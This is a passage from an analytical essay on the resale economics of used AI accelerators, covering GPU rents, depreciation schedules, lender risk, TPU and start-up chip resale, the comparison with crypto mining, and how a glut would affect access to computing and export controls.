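The owner would do better to switch the chip off only if rents fell by 78 percent, to about 60 cents an hour. The chip's resale price would fall long before that. At $1.00 an hour, a buyer who expected three more years of use should pay no more than $8,900, about a third of Stoa's price for an H100.

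Stoa's $25,860 equals about 20 months of earnings at today's rent, or three years' at October 2025's $1.70, so buyers already seem to be allowing for a large fall in rents. If they are, a return to $1.70 need not cause a crash in resale prices, but a fall to $1.00 would.

An owner who cannot get more electricity also has reason to retire a chip that still makes money, because a newer one might earn more from the same power. A B300 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the building's equipment. At Akash Network's August rents of $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300, with both rented 85 percent of the time, the H100 earned $2.05 an hour per kilowatt and the B300 earned $3.23.

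The owner has to buy the B300 first. Akash Network cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, costs $3.99 million, or about $55,000 per GPU. Spread over four years, that is 75 cents an hour per kilowatt, and subtracting it leaves $2.48 for the B300. Replacing the H100s was therefore worthwhile in August, before interest and installation costs, even if the owner gave the old chips away.

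Whether it pays to replace an old chip depends on rents. At Ornn's late-November prices, an H200 brought in $3.96 per kilowatt per hour. A B300 brought in $4.40, but only $3.65 after subtracting its purchase cost, so the owner would do better to keep the H200. A shortage keeps old chips in service if it raises their rents more than those of new chips.

Many owners couldn't replace their old chips with new ones, because racks of new chips draw far more power and usually need liquid cooling, which older buildings lack. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* lists power limits and old buildings among the reasons A100s still make money. New systems will also become more expensive. Akash Network cites reports that prices will rise by around 17 percent for systems shipping from early 2027, and Morgan Stanley puts a rack of Vera Rubin chips at $7.8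 million. A chip retired from a crowded data centre can still be valuable to buyers with spare power, and serving those buyers is a large part of the second-hand market's purpose.

### How many years a GPU lasts

Companies spread the price of a server over its expected useful life, rather than charging it all against profit in the year they buy it. The annual charge is called depreciation. Assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher but doesn't change how much cash the company has spent.

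The large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five to six years. In 2025 two of them changed their estimates in opposite directions. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster, and expected this to lower its operating profit for the year by about $0.7 billion. Meta raised the life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, and expected this to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Their estimates ended up closer together, but the opposite changes show how much freedom managers have in setting them.

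In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that the big cloud companies depreciate their chips over far too many years. Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, so Burry expected the old ones to lose their value within two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

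Shortening the depreciation period from six years to three doubles the annual charge, from $167 million to $333 million for $1 billion of servers. Burry's $176 billion averages about $59 billion a year over three years, which is the extra charge this change would add on roughly $350 billion of servers.

Suppose an H100 and its share of the server cost $40,000. Depreciation is $6,700 a year over six years and $13,300 over three. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, the owner makes an annual profit of about $9,200 with six-year depreciation and $2,600 with three-year. At $1.70 an hour, the owner makes $1,500 a year with six-year depreciation but loses $5,100 with three-year. The assumed life can therefore determine whether renting out GPUs is profitable.

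A late correction would raise the annual charge more. A company that has used the six-year schedule for two years still has $667 million of its $1 billion on the books. If it then decides that the servers will last only three years in total, it has to charge that $667 million in the third year, four times what it had planned.

CoreWeave and Nvidia disputed Burry's argument. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told CNBC that when one contract for a batch of H100s expired, a customer immediately rebooked them for 95 percent of the original price, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years ago were still running at full capacity.

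Both companies benefit if investors believe that GPUs last, but Intrator's reply is stronger because it includes a price, and a chip can be in use all day and still earn very little. SemiAnalysis has since found the same pattern more widely, with customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they signed two or three years earlier. In August 2026, Intrator added that CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

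These cases are evidence against a useful life of two or three years. They also disprove, at least as a general rule, an unnamed Google engineer's 2024 claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. But all this evidence comes from a period of shortage, and SemiAnalysis says that high rents lengthen a GPU's useful life. Nobody yet knows how a large stock of five-year-old GPUs would fare when new ones are plentiful.

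Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year. If new chips were freely available and nothing else affected its price, a year-old chip would be worth 1 ÷ 1.49, or 67 percent, of its original price. The next table compares this with the value left in the company's books.

| Age | Value against new chips | Books, six-year life | Books, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
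| 1 year | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 years | 45% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 years | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 years | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 years | 14% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 years | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The first column somewhat overstates the value of old chips, since they also use more power for the same work and have fewer years left. Even so, the six-year schedule looks wrong mainly because it charges too little depreciation in the early years, and the three-year schedule because it writes off chips that still have some value. Burry is probably right that normal competition would leave the chips' book values too high, and the cloud companies are right that the chips keep earning money for five or six years.

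### Who would bear the loss

The owner of a GPU takes the first loss when its resale price falls, unless a customer has already agreed to pay for several years. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers usually secure large amounts of computing power through four- or five-year contracts, and some now pay more than 20 percent in advance. If rents halve a year into such a contract, the customer overpays. The start-ups now looking for subtenants are in this position.

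Owners can limit their losses by planning for resale. Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) that they should plan a chip's next use before installing it. Re-Teck sells this kind of service, but the advice makes sense in a market with few buyers for very large lots.

Suppliers sometimes take on part of the risk to help sell their chips. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This promise costs Nvidia nothing in a shortage, but in a glut it would have to pay for idle GPUs while selling fewer new ones. Large cloud companies give a similar guarantee when they sign a long contract with a smaller company and pass the computing power on to an AI developer.

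CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries that own the GPUs and the customer contracts, and the lenders can claim both. It raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $2.6 billion in July 2025. The interest rate on the first loan was 9.62 percentage points above the usual benchmark for dollar loans. The rate on the 2025 loan, which is due in 2030, was 4 points above it, evidently because lenders had come to see the business as much safer.

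Suppose a lender advances $30,000 against a GPU and server that cost $40,000, and the borrower repays equal amounts over five years. After two years the borrower owes $18,000, and selling the machine at Stoa's H100 price of $25,860 would more than cover the debt. If that price halved, the lender would lose about $5,100, plus the cost of collecting and selling the machine.

A lender needs to sell the GPUs only if the customer stops paying. SemiAnalysis says that cloud companies match the length of the loan to the length of the contract, which removes most of the risk from changing rents. Lenders to Bitcoin miners had no such contracts. But a few AI developers account for much of the demand for GPUs, and most of them depend on investors' money. If one failed, its contracts would end and its GPUs would all return to the market together, just as their price was falling. A loan backed by a contract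 with a large, profitable cloud company is much safer.

### Three kinds of hardware

GPUs have the best prospects on the second-hand market because many kinds of buyer can use them and the software is free and familiar. But dominance in software may matter less than it seems. Standard Mobile Company reports that in April 2026 AMD's MI250X, which has far fewer users than Nvidia's chips, sold for 30 to 40 percent of its original price. Nvidia's A100 was selling for about 29 percent, based on the midpoints of its new and used price ranges. Both figures come from one reseller, so they are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that buyers avoided the AMD chip.

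Captive chips, which a company designs for its own use, have had almost no open resale market. Google has kept its TPUs in its own data centres, with its own racks and networks, so another company could not easily run a used one. Google can instead move an old TPU from training to search, advertising or video. Amin Vahdat, who manages Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. This suggests that TPUs have a long working life, but their resale value is unknown because no outsider has bid for them.

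This may change now that Google sells TPUs to other companies. Anthropic, for example, would have few buyers for a large number of used TPUs apart from Google and a handful of other AI developers. Those buyers would probably be short of money at the same time as Anthropic, by Shleifer and Vishny's argument about specialised machines. A TPU bought outright therefore carries more resale risk than a GPU, though anyone who rents TPUs in Google's cloud already knows how to use them.

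Start-ups' chips are the riskiest, because a company that closes leaves nobody to update their software. The chips still work, but they gradually lose the ability to run what customers want. A buyer could hire ten engineers to maintain the software for about $3 million a year. That would cost $435 a year per chip if spread over the 6,900 accelerators from a 300-wafer run, but $8,800 if spread over the roughly 340 chips that Graphcore may have sold in 2022. The higher figure is more than an H100 earns in a year at a rent of $1.70.

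Low volume therefore raises the design cost per chip and later leaves too few copies to pay for upkeep. A sale of the company can prevent the loss of upkeep, as when SoftBank bought Graphcore and kept it going. There are almost no public records of resale prices for start-up accelerators, which probably means that few people buy them used.

### How far the mining comparison holds

Like cryptocurrency miners, GPU owners could all have to sell at once, because they have borrowed heavily, depend on the same few AI developers, and are adding capacity at the same time. Newer GPUs also quickly replace older ones.

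On 6 December 2026, electricity took about 85 percent of the income from Bitmain's S21 XP mining machine, compared with about 5 percent for the H100 in the example above. A further 20 percent fall in income would therefore make the S21 XP run at a loss, but would cut the H100's margin by only about a quarter. Where power is scarce, however, operators can still replace an H100 with a better chip, just as they can replace a mining machine with a GPU.

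The comparison fails because an H100 can do many tasks, so its owner can switch from training to answering questions, generating video or scientific work. New software also gives old GPUs new uses. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), a study by Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, support the value of older GPUs. In the study, the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Running such a model on rented GPUs cost 12 to 35 cents per million tokens of output if the chips were always busy. Few owners keep their chips fully busy, so actual costs will be higher.

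AI also has no fixed payout like Bitcoin's, so people can use more computing as it gets cheaper. But extra use does not guarantee extra income. If the price of a token halves, AI companies earn more, and have more to spend on chips, only if people use more than twice as many tokens.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used far more AI, but their spending growth slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. GPU rents rose over the same year, so AI developers were paying more for computing while charging less for tokens. They can't do that indefinitely without new money from investors. If that money ran out, demand for GPUs could fall quickly even while people were using more AI than ever.

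A fall of 50 to 70 percent from today's resale prices is easy to imagine. H100s would then sell for roughly $8,000 to $13,000, which fits rents of $1.00 to $1.70 an hour. A fall of more than 90 percent, as happened with mining hardware, would require rents to stay close to $0.60 an hour for years. That could happen to the oldest GPUs, but the whole market would fall that far only with a surplus much larger than the one that appeared in November.

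### What a glut would mean for access and export controls

A glut would help people who can't afford AI computing now. A university or start-up pays about $128,000 a month for 64 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, and would pay about $47,000 at $1.00. Smaller companies already have more choice. 凤凰网 reports that the largest customers took nearly all new capacity for most of 2026, on contracts of up to five years. It also reports that buyers can now order up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. SpaceX's cut brought its price for small customers down to about what it charges Anthropic and Google.

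The benefit might not reach companies that want to train the largest models. Elon Musk responded to the November figures by saying that rents were falling for groups of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slow connections between them, but still rising sharply for large groups with fast connections. Musk has an interest in saying this because he runs SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, but he is right to distinguish the two. A thousand separate used servers can run models that answer customers' questions, but without fast connections they can't easily train one large model together.

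Export controls affect prices both inside and outside China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has recently tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI* that this could free computing power for American developers in the short term. The 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity that lost its tenants would power about 144,000 GB300s. The policy lowers rents, which hurts the owners of those chips and benefits their new customers.

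In China the effect has been the reverse, and A100 server prices have tripled. A glut in America would widen the price gap between the two countries. If A100s fell to $3,000 in the United States while Chinese buyers still paid $10,000, a smuggler could make $7,000 on each before costs. Used chips may also be harder to trace than new ones, because they pass through brokers and small resellers instead of coming straight from Nvidia's main customers. Cheap second-hand GPUs could therefore make export controls harder to enforce, while making AI computing more affordable elsewhere.
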